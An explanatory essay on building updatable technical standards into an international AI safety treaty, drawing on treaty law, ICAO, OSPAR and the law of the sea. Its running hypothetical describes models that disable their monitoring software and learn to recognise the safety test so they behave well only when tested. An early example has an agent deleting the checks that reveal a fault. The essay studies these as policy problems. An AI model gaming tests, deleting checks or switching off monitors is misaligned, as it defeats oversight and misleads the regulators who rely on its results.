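# Writing fast-changing technical safety standards into international agreements

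## Why a treaty on AI safety would need rules that can change

States use treaties to set common safety rules for activities that cross borders, such as flying, shipping and the trade in dangerous chemicals. Many of these rules cover technical details, including how much of a substance a country may produce and how a shipyard must build a tanker. Knowledge about these details keeps growing after governments sign, so treaty lawyers have developed several ways to revise technical rules without negotiating a new treaty each time.

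Rules that can change are especially necessary for AI safety because a treaty takes years to negotiate and is hard to amend, while the methods for making AI systems safe, and for showing that they are safe, change within months. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a July 2026 speech in Geneva (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*) that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone, including its builders, can keep up with.

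### Alignment and assurance

A treaty on advanced AI would mostly concern frontier systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. One of the two separate problems it would have to deal with is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. For example, an AI agent asked to repair faulty software might follow the instruction in a way nobody intended, by deleting the checks that reveal the fault. Developers cannot rule this out by inspecting the code, because a model learns its behaviour from large amounts of data and feedback rather than having it written line by line by engineers.

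Assurance means producing evidence that a system is safe enough, through tests, audits, monitoring and argument. A developer may be unable to show that a safe model is safe, or may have many passed tests for a model that is unsafe. Foreign governments see only the evidence, so any duty that states can check on one another will in practice be largely a duty to produce assurance.

Suppose a treaty requires every developer of a frontier model to run one particular test before release. The test gives the model ordinary work in a simulated company network and an opportunity to switch off the software that monitors it. The model passes if it takes that opportunity in no more than 1 of every 1,000 runs. The test works well when the treaty is signed. A few years later, models have become good at telling simulated networks from real ones, perhaps because their training data included descriptions of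 the test, and they leave the monitoring software on whenever they recognise the test.

A model that recognises when it is being tested can pass a test it ought to fail. Let *p* be the rate at which the model would switch off its monitor in real use, and *r* the share of test runs it recognises as tests. If it behaves well in the runs it recognises and as usual in the rest, the test measures a rate of (1 − *r*) × *p*. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and *p* is 1 in 100. If the model recognises nine runs in ten, the measured rate is 1 in 1,000 and it passes. The developer has complied fully with the treaty, but the model's rate in real use is still ten times the limit.

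### Precise rules and vague rules

The example shows what happens to a precise rule when the facts it is based on change. Such a rule can also waste effort, since a developer with a better test must keep running the old one. But a state that slows down its own companies wants to know that companies in rival states face the same restriction, and it can check this only if the rule is precise.

Negotiators could leave the test out of the treaty and have states promise only that every frontier model will be "adequately aligned" before release. That wording would still make sense in twenty years, but it would let one government accept a developer's own report while another demanded six months of outside testing, and both could claim to be keeping the same promise.

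General treaty law does not close that gap. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies how states make, interpret and change treaties, requires them to perform a treaty in good faith and to read its terms by their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. A government that did nothing at all would breach these rules, but the rules cannot turn the word "adequately" into a specific threshold. Under Article 31, later practice can settle the meaning of a vague term only if it establishes that the states bound by the treaty agree on that meaning, so it does not help two governments that disagree about testing.

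A common compromise puts the general duty in the main text and the detail in an annex, a technical part attached to the treaty. This makes the document tidier, but the detail is no easier to change unless the negotiators give the annex its own amendment procedure. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties counts annexes as part of a treaty's text, so without such a procedure, replacing a test in the annex means amending the treaty.

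### How a text becomes binding

Making a treaty takes several steps, and the United Nations convention on treaties sets default rules for most of them. Negotiators first adopt a text. At an international conference, adoption requires the support of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Elsewhere, it requires the consent of every state that helped draft the text. Representatives then authenticate the text, often by signing it, which makes the wording final.

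A state can become bound by a treaty as soon as it signs, if the treaty provides for that. Governments more often sign major treaties subject to ratification, a later act by which the state consents internationally to be bound. This gives a government time to win approval at home, which in the United States requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present. Until it ratifies, a state that has signed is only obliged not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. States that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

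The treaty still has to enter into force. Most treaties set their own condition, such as a minimum number of ratifications. Without one, Article 24 makes everyone wait until all the negotiating states have consented. Only when a state has consented and the treaty is in force for it does that state become a party. (Bodies such as the European Union can be parties to some treaties too.)

The Vienna Convention itself took more than ten and a half years to enter into force. States concluded it on 23 May 1969, and it took effect on 27 January 1980. A treaty with urgent political support can enter into force much faster, and Article 25 of the Convention lets states apply a treaty provisionally before then. But unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can end provisional application for itself simply by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

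### What happens when the parties amend a treaty

An amendment is a formal change to a treaty, and by default it goes through the same process as a new treaty. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, reprinted in full in *Session 11 VCLT Articles 39. and 40*, allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement and subjects that agreement to the Convention's ordinary rules on concluding treaties and bringing them into force. Governments negotiate the amendment, sign it, take it home for approval and wait for enough others to do the same.

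Under Article 40, every party to a multilateral treaty has a right to take part in negotiating an amendment, but none has to accept the result. An amending agreement does not bind a party that stays out of it (Article 40, reproduced in the case-law collection of the Institute for Human Rights and Development in Africa). Between that party and those that accepted the change, the old text still applies under Article 30, because it is the only text both sides have consented to. Unless it expresses a different intention, a state that joins after the amendment has entered into force becomes a party to the amended treaty, and also to the unamended treaty in its dealings with any party that refused the change.

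The testing example illustrates the rule. States A, B and C are parties to the original treaty. After models learn to recognise the test, an amendment replaces it with a new one. A and B accept the amendment, C does not, and D joins the treaty afterwards.

| Relationship | Test that applies |
|---|---|
| A and B | New test |
| A and C | Old test |
| B and C | Old test |
| D with A or B | New test |
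| D and C | Old test |

C has broken no rule, so A has no claim against it under the treaty, even if C's developers keep releasing models that pass a test everyone knows is worthless. Each further update can split the parties again. If every party accepts the updates in order but may stop accepting them at any point, five updates leave up to six versions of the testing duty in operation at once.

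Some treaties can work even when their parties are bound by different terms. When two states trade tariff cuts, it matters little to them if each has different terms with other states. Tests for dangerous behaviour are different, because a model released in one state can cause harm in another, whatever the second state requires of its own developers. The default rule also gives governments a reason to delay. A government that accepts a stricter test imposes costs on its own companies, while one that waits keeps the old terms and still benefits from its neighbours' caution. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports Guterres's warning that a "patchwork of incompatible rules" between countries "protects no one". Under Article 40, such a patchwork could develop within a single treaty.

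Article 41 provides a narrower route, which lets some of the parties change the treaty only among themselves if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor prohibits such changes, the change must not affect the other parties' rights and obligations or undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole. A group of willing states could use this route to adopt a better test quickly, but the old test would still apply to the other states, which may be the ones that matter most for AI safety.

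All of these are fallback rules, and Article 40 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. Negotiators can write in a different procedure from the start, and in several fields they have:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil flying, revises technical standards in annexes to its founding treaty and lets a state declare that its own rules differ.
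- At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, many technical changes take effect on a set date unless enough parties object first.
- The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, allows its parties to tighten limits on substances it already lists by a decision that binds them all.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

There is no binding global treaty on the safety of frontier AI. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and prescribes no tests for frontier models. But political attention has grown. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

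On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown, Guterres called on states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked for the framework within a year. It could start with only agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The word "framework" leaves open whether the result would be legally binding. Guterres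 also leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

Many of the states that would need to consent to a global treaty are new to the subject. allAfrica reports that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained in Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them. A fast update procedure could deepen that grievance if it moved decisions to a small technical committee.

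The larger obstacle is disagreement between the two leading AI powers. Four days before the Bridgetown summit, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, at the annual gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he granted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. China's published account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, so the two leaders differed more in stated attitude than in proposals. A government that distrusts global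 rules will look hardest at any clause that lets other states change those rules after signature, but a treaty would need such a clause to keep its testing requirements up to date.

In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, so its rules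 on amendment would not apply to a spoken understanding like this one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

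## How treaty text can point to a standard that changes

Negotiators can make a rule binding by referring to another document that contains it, instead of writing the rule into the treaty. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. A few words in the clause determine whether states are bound by the document's original version or by the latest version its publisher has issued, and therefore whether the clause keeps up with technology.

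### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference points to one dated version of a document. The OSPAR Convention, through which fifteen European states and the EU protect the North-East Atlantic from pollution, contains one. OSPAR's *Convention Text* (1992) defines the older Oslo Convention on dumping at sea as the 1972 agreement "as amended by the protocols of 2nd March 1983 and 5th December 1989". Any later protocol would fall outside that definition.

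With a fixed reference, a government knows exactly what it is accepting, and its parliament can read every word before ratification. But drafters do not always make clear that they want a fixed reference. Annex V of the OSPAR Convention takes its definition of "ecosystem" from "the Convention on Biological Diversity of 5 June 1992". The date could fix the definition as it stood that day, or it could only identify the treaty. Drafters can avoid this doubt by adding "as amended" or "as it stood on" that date.

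A moving reference points to a document as it is revised, so new versions bind without a new treaty. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), the main treaty on the use of the oceans, uses one for the rules of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Article 153 requires states to help secure compliance with "the rules, regulations and procedures of the Authority". The Authority did not exist when states signed the convention. It issued its first regulations on exploring for minerals in 2000 and a further set in 2010. States that sponsor mining companies had to make those companies obey both sets, though the states had ratified neither.

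When a state accepts a moving reference, it is agreeing to let a particular body write the rules more than it is agreeing to the current rules, so the choice of body matters a great deal. Every party to the law of the sea convention is a member of the Seabed Authority and can argue against a draft regulation there. A state would have no such opportunity if an AI treaty pointed to a test that a company or another government's agency publishes and revises. Some national constitutions also limit how far a government can accept rules that others will write later.

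### An annex with its own amendment rule

Negotiators can make an annex easier to change than the main text by removing steps from the amendment procedure, but how much easier depends on which steps they remove. Under the OSPAR Convention, a change to the main text needs a unanimous vote of the parties and then ratification. A change to an annex needs the votes of only three quarters of the parties bound by that annex, but they must still ratify it. The change enters into force once seven parties have ratified it, and only for those that have.

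This procedure stops one state from blocking a text, but it keeps the slowest step, ratification, which a new annex needs just as an amendment does. The parties adopted Annex V, on ecosystems and biological diversity, in 1998. It entered into force for the first seven parties in August 2000, for Germany in January 2002, for France in November 2004 and for Portugal in March 2006. Parties to the same convention therefore had different duties for more than five years.

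The convention also has a quicker route that does not involve annexes. The OSPAR Commission, where every party has a seat, can adopt a binding decision by a three-quarters majority if it cannot reach unanimity. After 200 days, the decision binds each party that voted for it, unless that party has given notice within that time that it cannot accept the decision. Three quarters of the parties must still support the decision for it to take effect. A party that voted against it can stay out indefinitely. An AI treaty could use the 200-day procedure for its annex, since an annex that had to go through ratification would gain it very little.

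### Best available techniques

An open phrase leaves out the document altogether and describes the standard in general words. The OSPAR Convention requires its parties to ensure the use of "best available techniques" against pollution, and an appendix defines these as "the latest stage of development (state of the art)" of processes, facilities or methods of operation that are practically suitable for limiting discharges, emissions and waste. To decide what qualifies, the parties must give special consideration to:

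- comparable methods that someone has recently tried with success
- advances in technology and scientific knowledge
- whether the technique is economically feasible
- time limits for installing it in new and existing plants
- the nature and volume of the pollution

The appendix therefore states that the best technique for a given process "will change with time". A factory that met the standard in 1995 may fail it in 2005 with the same equipment, even though nobody has amended the treaty.

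In practice, the meaning of "best available techniques" changes less freely than this suggests. The convention requires the parties to define how these techniques apply to a particular programme, and then to ensure the use of the techniques "as so defined". A government accused of tolerating old equipment could reply that the parties had never defined anything newer for that industry. OSPAR's *Best Available Techniques (BAT) & Best Environmental Practices (BEP)* reports that the organisation has adopted many decisions and recommendations of this kind for particular industries.

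Governments still argue over the details of these documents, even when they are not binding. In 1994 the commission for an earlier treaty on land-based pollution made a non-binding recommendation to use the best available techniques in new aluminium plants. It passed by a three-quarters majority, with reservations from Germany and the UK, according to UK Parliament's *Sea Pollution*.

"Best available" also ties the standard to existing methods, which may not be good enough for some AI risks. The OSPAR appendix addresses the equivalent problem in pollution control by requiring the parties to apply additional measures if the best available techniques do not produce "environmentally acceptable results". An AI clause that borrowed the phrase without this safeguard would allow the release of a model that had undergone the best available tests, even if the people who designed those tests did not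 trust them.

### When shipping standards become "generally accepted"

The law of the sea convention uses a different kind of open phrase, which refers to standards that states have made elsewhere. Article 94 requires each state, when it sets safety measures for ships flying its flag, to conform to "generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices". Article 211 requires the state's laws on pollution from those ships to have at least the same effect as "generally accepted international rules and standards". Lawyers call these clauses rules of reference. The standards come mainly from the IMO, the UN shipping agency.

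The technique dates from the 1950s, as Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) recounts in *The Normative Porosity of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea*. Ships had followed common rules for avoiding collisions since the mid-nineteenth century, but no treaty made those rules compulsory. Manley Hudson, a member of the UN's International Law Commission, wanted every state to observe them. Customary law, which develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it, formed too slowly to keep up with changing technical rules. States therefore put a reference to generally accepted standards into the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, and later into the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea.

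Neither convention defines "generally accepted", and lawyers have disagreed about how much acceptance is enough. W. van Reenen argued in 1981 that a standard had to be customary law already, but Cavalcanti de Mello Filho finds virtually no support for that view today. René-Jean Dupuy and Daniel Vignes wrote in 1991 that the degree of acceptance must be very high. A committee of the International Law Association concluded in 2000 that state practice matters most and the document's legal status is secondary. On the committee's view, a non-binding guideline could qualify if most of the world's fleets follow it, and a treaty that many states have ratified but few apply might not qualify.

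Writers also disagree about whether a state consents to rules that a convention only refers to. An article from IMLI (2020), the IMO's International Maritime Law Institute, takes the narrow view that the IMO's detailed rules cannot bind states that are not party to the treaties containing them. Louis Sohn had argued in 1986 that a state consents to such rules indirectly when it joins the convention that refers to them. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho considers the matter settled in Sohn's favour. Sohn's reading also makes better sense of the text, because a clause that bound only states that had already accepted each rule would add little except the chance to bring a case before the convention's tribunals.

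Tribunals have rarely had to apply the phrase. The main example is the South China Sea arbitration, which the Philippines brought against China in 2013. The Philippines complained that Chinese law enforcement vessels had manoeuvred dangerously near Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both countries claim. In 2016 the tribunal held that Article 94 incorporated the 1972 collision regulations and that China had broken six of them. The Philippines had ratified the regulations only in 2013, after the incidents, but the tribunal found that they were already generally accepted by then. The award gives Sohn only limited support, because China had joined the regulations in 1980 and so the tribunal did not have to hold a state to a rule that the state had never accepted.

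The verb that introduces a reference to outside rules can matter as much as the reference itself. On pollution from land and through the air, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states only to "take into account" international rules. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) accepted that these rules include the Paris Agreement on climate change, but Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that this made almost no practical difference. He also cites Bernard Oxman's argument that a global standard must be precise enough for states to apply it uniformly. By that test, a declaration that AI should be "safe and trustworthy" would not become a standard even if every government endorsed it.

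For AI, the greater difficulty with "generally accepted" is that acceptance takes time. States would have to use a test widely before it counted as generally accepted, and by then models might have learned to recognise it.

### Due diligence and the courts

Some treaty duties mention no technique or standard and require only that a state take proper care, which lawyers call due diligence. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), from the seabed chamber of ITLOS, explains how this duty changes. The Seabed Authority had asked what a state must do when it sponsors a mining company. The chamber answered that a state with a duty "to ensure" the company's compliance must do its utmost to secure it, which includes adopting suitable laws and enforcing them with some vigilance, but does not have to guarantee it.

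The ITLOS chamber called due diligence a "variable concept". Measures that were careful enough at one time may fall short later because of new scientific or technological knowledge, and riskier activities demand more care. The chamber applied this idea to the International Seabed Authority's own regulations. The older set, on metal-rich lumps called nodules, mentioned only the "best technology" available to the company. The newer set, on sulphide deposits, required "best environmental practices". The chamber held that states should read the older regulations in light of the newer ones unless there was a specific reason not to, so the sulphide rules raised the standard for nodules. Drafters who want a reference to stay fixed would be wise to say so expressly.

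In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, found that states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. It called the standard "stringent" because the risk is so serious. The standard depends partly on the available science and technology. States must actively look for scientific information, and the court expects them to use readily available technology that can deal with a risk. Cost and national capacity also count, so a rich state must do more than a poor one, and a state's duties grow as its economy does.

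The International Court of Justice also held that "current standards" help to determine what due diligence requires, and that these can come from non-binding texts, including "recommended technical norms and practices". A government could therefore vote for a standard it understands to be voluntary, and a court could later use that standard to judge its conduct. The opinion concerns environmental harm, and advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do. But if an AI treaty required due diligence, a tribunal would probably reason similarly and consider the tests that the leading testing institutes recommended at the time.

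This lets the duty last a long time, but it gives a developer little guidance before a release. A court decides afterwards whether a state was careful enough. The Philippines waited about three years for its award, and developers can release and replace several generations of AI models in that time.

### Standards written by private bodies

Many technical standards come from private organisations. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. A treaty can give these standards legal effect without naming each one. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade does this in Article 2.4, which requires governments to use "relevant international standards" as a basis for their mandatory product rules. Governments can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate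 aim, such as protecting health.

The reference to international standards changes as the standards do, as a dispute between Peru and the European Communities over tinned fish showed. A 1989 European regulation allowed only one species to be sold as sardines, while an international food standard allowed others under names such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the European Communities in 2002. It held that Article 2.4 applied to existing regulations as well as new ones, and that a standard could count even if the body that wrote it had not adopted it by consensus. But in a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to recognise a standard from a group that new members could join only by invitation. A test written by a closed group of AI companies or governments could fail for the same reason.

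Article 2.4 limits how governments regulate but does not oblige them to regulate, so it would do little to make a reluctant government act. A state with no testing requirement for AI would not breach it.

Another problem with private standards is that their publishers usually sell them. In the EU, products that follow a harmonised standard, written by a European standards body at the European Commission's request, are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models also provide for harmonised standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the publishers' commercial interests, including copyright.

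On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the two organisations (FRA, *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*, 2024). It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) called the ruling's scope "somewhat ambiguous", but argued that the ruling obliges the EU to publish these standards without waiting for a request. In December 2024 ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, sued the Commission, arguing that it should have assessed separately whether the public interest extends to international standards (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025).

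The court returned to the subject in April 2026, in a case about cigarettes. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and requires measurement by ISO methods. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that these methods ignore how people smoke, since smokers cover part of the filter with their fingers and lips. A Rotterdam court agreed that the ISO method did not take enough account of this. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) reports that people must have free access to the ISO standards, at the EU's expense where necessary, but that the foundation could not insist on a different method because it had seen the standards. CEN and CENELEC (2026), two of the European standards bodies, welcomed the judgment and noted that it did not affect their copyright.

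The cigarette case closely resembles the AI test that models learn to recognise. In both, the law names a measurement that understates what happens in real use, and a critic who can show this must still accept the result. The demand for public access is harder to apply to AI safety tests. If a test is fully public, developers may train their models on it, deliberately or by accident, and the test then loses its value. A treaty body could publish the method and the pass mark but keep the test scenarios secret, although outsiders would then have to trust whoever runs the test.

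### One AI duty in four forms

The monitoring test from the earlier example shows how each kind of drafting would work in practice. Suppose an AI treaty enters into force in 2028, and an expert committee publishes version 1 of the test that year. In 2029 researchers show that new models recognise the test, and the committee issues version 2 in January 2030. In 2031 a developer in State C releases a model that passes version 1 but fails version 2, and State A complains.

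Each version of the duty begins with the same words: "Each Party shall ensure that no developer under its jurisdiction releases a frontier model unless ..."

| Form | Rest of the clause | What A could hold C to in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | "... the model has passed the Monitoring Test, version 1, of 1 March 2028." | Version 1 only. The model passed, so A has no case. |
| Moving reference | "... the model has passed the Monitoring Test, as the Committee revises it from time to time." | Version 2, whether or not C agreed with the revision. |
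| Annex with its own amendment rule | "... the model has passed the tests in Annex A." A three-quarters vote can amend the annex, with effect after 200 days for every Party that has not objected. | Version 2, if the parties put it in the annex in time and C did not object. |
| Open phrase | "... the developer has used the best available techniques to show that the model will not disable its monitoring." | Whatever a tribunal finds was the best available technique in 2031. Version 2 would be strong evidence. |

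Even if the model failed the applicable test, A would not automatically win. If a tribunal followed ITLOS and read "shall ensure" as a duty of due diligence, C could defend itself by showing that it had required the test by law, inspected the developer and acted on warning signs. Its defence would be much weaker if it had never made version 2 compulsory at home. Negotiators who want a stricter duty could make each state answerable for every release, but governments would be slower to sign.

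The open phrase is most useful in 2029, after researchers have exposed the flaw and before the committee has replaced the test. During those months, the other three clauses still require only version 1. Under the open phrase, A could argue that a better method already existed because another laboratory had tried one successfully. A would have to prove this with expert evidence, and the opposing government could produce its own experts.

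## Aviation: ICAO standards and the right to declare a difference

Since the 1940s, civil aviation has revised its technical rules through annexes with their own amendment procedure. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, created ICAO to write and update standards. A state may depart from a standard if it declares the difference. ICAO has 193 member states, including the United States and China, so the procedure already works at the scale a global AI treaty would need.

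Aviation treaties change much more slowly than the annexes. A preliminary report (ICAO, 2025) describes ICAO's treaty-making process as "exceedingly slow" and notes that governments, industry and ICAO staff have looked for alternatives.

### Standards and recommended practices

Under Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, each state "undertakes to collaborate in securing the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in aviation rules. The article also directs ICAO to adopt standards and recommended practices and to amend them as necessary. It lists subjects such as airworthiness, pilot licences and accident investigation, then adds a general category for other matters of safety, regularity and efficiency. ICAO has used that category to regulate unlisted subjects, including aircraft noise. An AI treaty would need a similar general clause, because its drafters could not list every dangerous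 ability that later models might have.

Article 54(l) makes the Council, a governing body of 36 states, responsible for adopting the standards and designating them as annexes "for convenience". The phrase suggests that these annexes, despite their name, are separate from the treaty's text, so changing them does not amend the treaty.

ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, a paper for the organisation's 2013 Assembly, reproduces the definitions of standards and recommended practices. A standard is a specification that states need to apply uniformly for the safety or regularity of international flying. States "will conform" to it, and a state that cannot do so must notify the Council. Uniform application of a recommended practice is only desirable. States "will endeavour to conform", and the Convention does not require them to report it when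 they do not, although the Assembly urges them to. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes and six related sets of procedures.

### From proposal to applicable rule

A new or revised standard goes through seven steps, the first five of which Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* describes:

1. **Proposal.** A state, an industry group, a regional body or an accident investigator suggests a change, and ICAO adds it to its work programme.
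2. **Expert panel.** Specialists from governments and industry draft the text.
3. **Technical review.** The Air Navigation Commission, a group of experts whom states nominate and the Council appoints, examines the draft.
4. **Consultation.** ICAO sends the draft to all its member states and to industry. States should have at least three months to comment.
5. **Adoption.** The commission revises the draft and recommends it to the Council. Adoption takes a two-thirds vote, which is 24 of the 36 members.
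6. **Disapproval period.** States have at least three months to object. Under Article 90, the change becomes effective at the end of the period unless a majority of all member states have registered disapproval.
7. **Applicability date.** From this later date, states must apply the standard or have declared a difference.

A proposal typically takes about two years to reach adoption, according to ICAO, although the organisation can speed up an urgent one.

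ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) shows how long the remaining steps take. The amendment changes the rules on safety management, the systems that regulators and airlines use to find risks before they cause accidents. One change extends the rules to some operators of remotely piloted aircraft. The Council adopted the amendment on 23 June 2025, gave states until 4 November to disapprove, and set it to become applicable on 26 November 2026, 17 months after adoption. Since a routine change usually takes two years to reach the Council, one that then followed this schedule would take nearly three and a half years in all.

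The procedure requires very little active consent. In its letter on Annex 19, ICAO told governments that it would treat silence as a lack of disapproval. Twenty-four states, about one in eight members, can therefore make a standard by voting for it, unless 97 states object. Governments outside the Council have some influence because they can comment on drafts, send representatives to the commission's technical groups, and attend Council discussions that especially affect them, though without a vote.

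No majority of states appears ever to have disapproved an annex or an amendment, but this does not mean that every government has been happy with every standard. A government that dislikes one would have to persuade 96 others to object within a few months, whereas it can declare a difference on its own. In practice, the right to differ therefore protects a dissatisfied state much better than the disapproval vote does.

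ICAO's Council may skip consultation when it considers a matter urgent, and may approve detailed technical specifications without consulting states if experts have checked them properly. But the Assembly has agreed that ICAO should not amend any annex more than once in a calendar year, because national regulators need stable rules. An AI treaty that copied this limit might have to leave a test in force for months after researchers had shown that models could recognise it.

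### What a state must declare

Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply fully with a standard, or that considers different rules necessary, must notify ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules to match must give notice within 60 days of adoption or indicate what it intends to do. The Council must then inform all other states.

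In practice, ICAO gives states more time to report differences than the treaty's wording allows. Sixty days from the adoption of the Annex 19 amendment would have ended on 22 August 2025, but ICAO asked states to report their differences by 26 October 2026, a month before the new text was due to become applicable. The later date lets a government describe the rules it will have when the standard applies, but it leaves other states uncertain for longer about what those rules will be.

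ICAO sorts differences into three categories:

- **Category A:** the state's rule is stricter than the standard or adds a further obligation.
- **Category B:** the state uses a different kind of rule or another means of reaching the same objective.
- **Category C:** the state's rule protects less, or the state has applied the standard only partly or not at all.

A declaration must identify the paragraph concerned, explain the difference and the reasons for it, and state any plans to comply later. It must cover practice as well as law, so a state that copies a standard into its regulations but has no inspectors to enforce it may still have a difference to report. A state that objects to an amendment during the disapproval period must still make a separate declaration.

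A state needs no approval to declare a difference, and Article 38 sets no expiry date for one. ICAO describes its standards as having "conditional binding force", meaning that a standard binds a state unless the state has declared a difference. A new standard therefore binds a state that says nothing, whereas under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a state that ignores an amendment keeps its old obligations.

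Many states nevertheless fail to tell ICAO when their rules or practices differ from its standards. In a 2013 paper, ICAO called the state of notification "far from satisfactory", and in its 2025 letter on Annex 19 it still found the timeliness of notifications "not entirely satisfactory". The 2013 paper attributed the problem mainly to weak administration. Most of the states that had failed in this duty had no effective procedure for identifying differences, and 52% of the states ICAO had audited had no formal training programme for the staff involved. Frequent amendments and translation into languages that ICAO does not use made the work harder.

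ICAO was also slow to publish its printed lists of differences. An analysis of the lists found cases in which publication came 8 to 45 months after an amendment became applicable, 22 months on average. ICAO has since encouraged states to file differences electronically.

An undeclared difference can be more dangerous than a declared one, because other governments may assume that the state complies. This would be a serious problem for AI, where many governments have few technical staff and tests may change several times a year. If a treaty treated silence as compliance, some states would appear to comply when they had not read the new test.

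### Why states follow standards they could refuse

The strongest reason to comply is access to other countries. The state that registers an aircraft certifies it as airworthy and licenses its crew. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, other states must recognise those certificates and licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, an airline might need separate approval for its aircraft and pilots in every country on its routes.

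A state can set domestic rules that fall short of the minimum standards, but other states then do not have to recognize the certificates and licenses it issues under those rules. If an aircraft failed to meet an international airworthiness standard when its state certified it, Article 39 requires the certificate to list every shortfall. Article 40 then bars the aircraft from international flights unless each state it enters gives permission. The same restriction applies to pilots who fall short of licensing standards.

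The right to differ applies everywhere except over the high seas, where Article 12 provides that the rules of the air "shall be those established under this Convention". No state controls that airspace, and two aircraft following different rules could collide there.

For decades, governments had no systematic way to find out whether a foreign state enforced the standards it claimed to follow. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines flew to the United States or wanted to. It puts a country that falls short of ICAO standards in Category 2, and that country's airlines cannot start new services to the United States or expand existing ones. The restriction applies to all of them, even the safe ones, which gives the whole industry a reason to press its government for better oversight. In 1996 European countries began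 a programme of inspecting foreign aircraft at their airports.

These national programmes pushed ICAO to create its own. In 1998 its Assembly agreed to regular, mandatory audits of every member state's safety oversight. In the first round, ICAO audited 181 states between March 1999 and July 2004 and found oversight problems in many of them. ICAO publishes audit results but cannot punish a state for bad ones. The results matter because other governments, airlines and passengers can act on them.

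Penalties for falling short of ICAO standards come from foreign regulators. An airline from outside the EU needs authorisation from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, before it can operate there commercially. The airline must show that it complies with the applicable ICAO standards, according to EASA's *New ICAO standards for aircraft tracking*. Many bilateral treaties that open routes between two countries also contain a safety clause. If one government finds that the other country does not maintain ICAO's minimum standards, it can ask for corrections and eventually suspend the flying rights of that country's airlines.

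Under this arrangement, states may still refuse a standard, but for most of them the consequences would be too severe. It is most effective against countries whose airlines depend on large foreign markets. A small country's regulator has much less leverage over the United States and the EU than they have over it.

### Tracking aircraft after flight MH370

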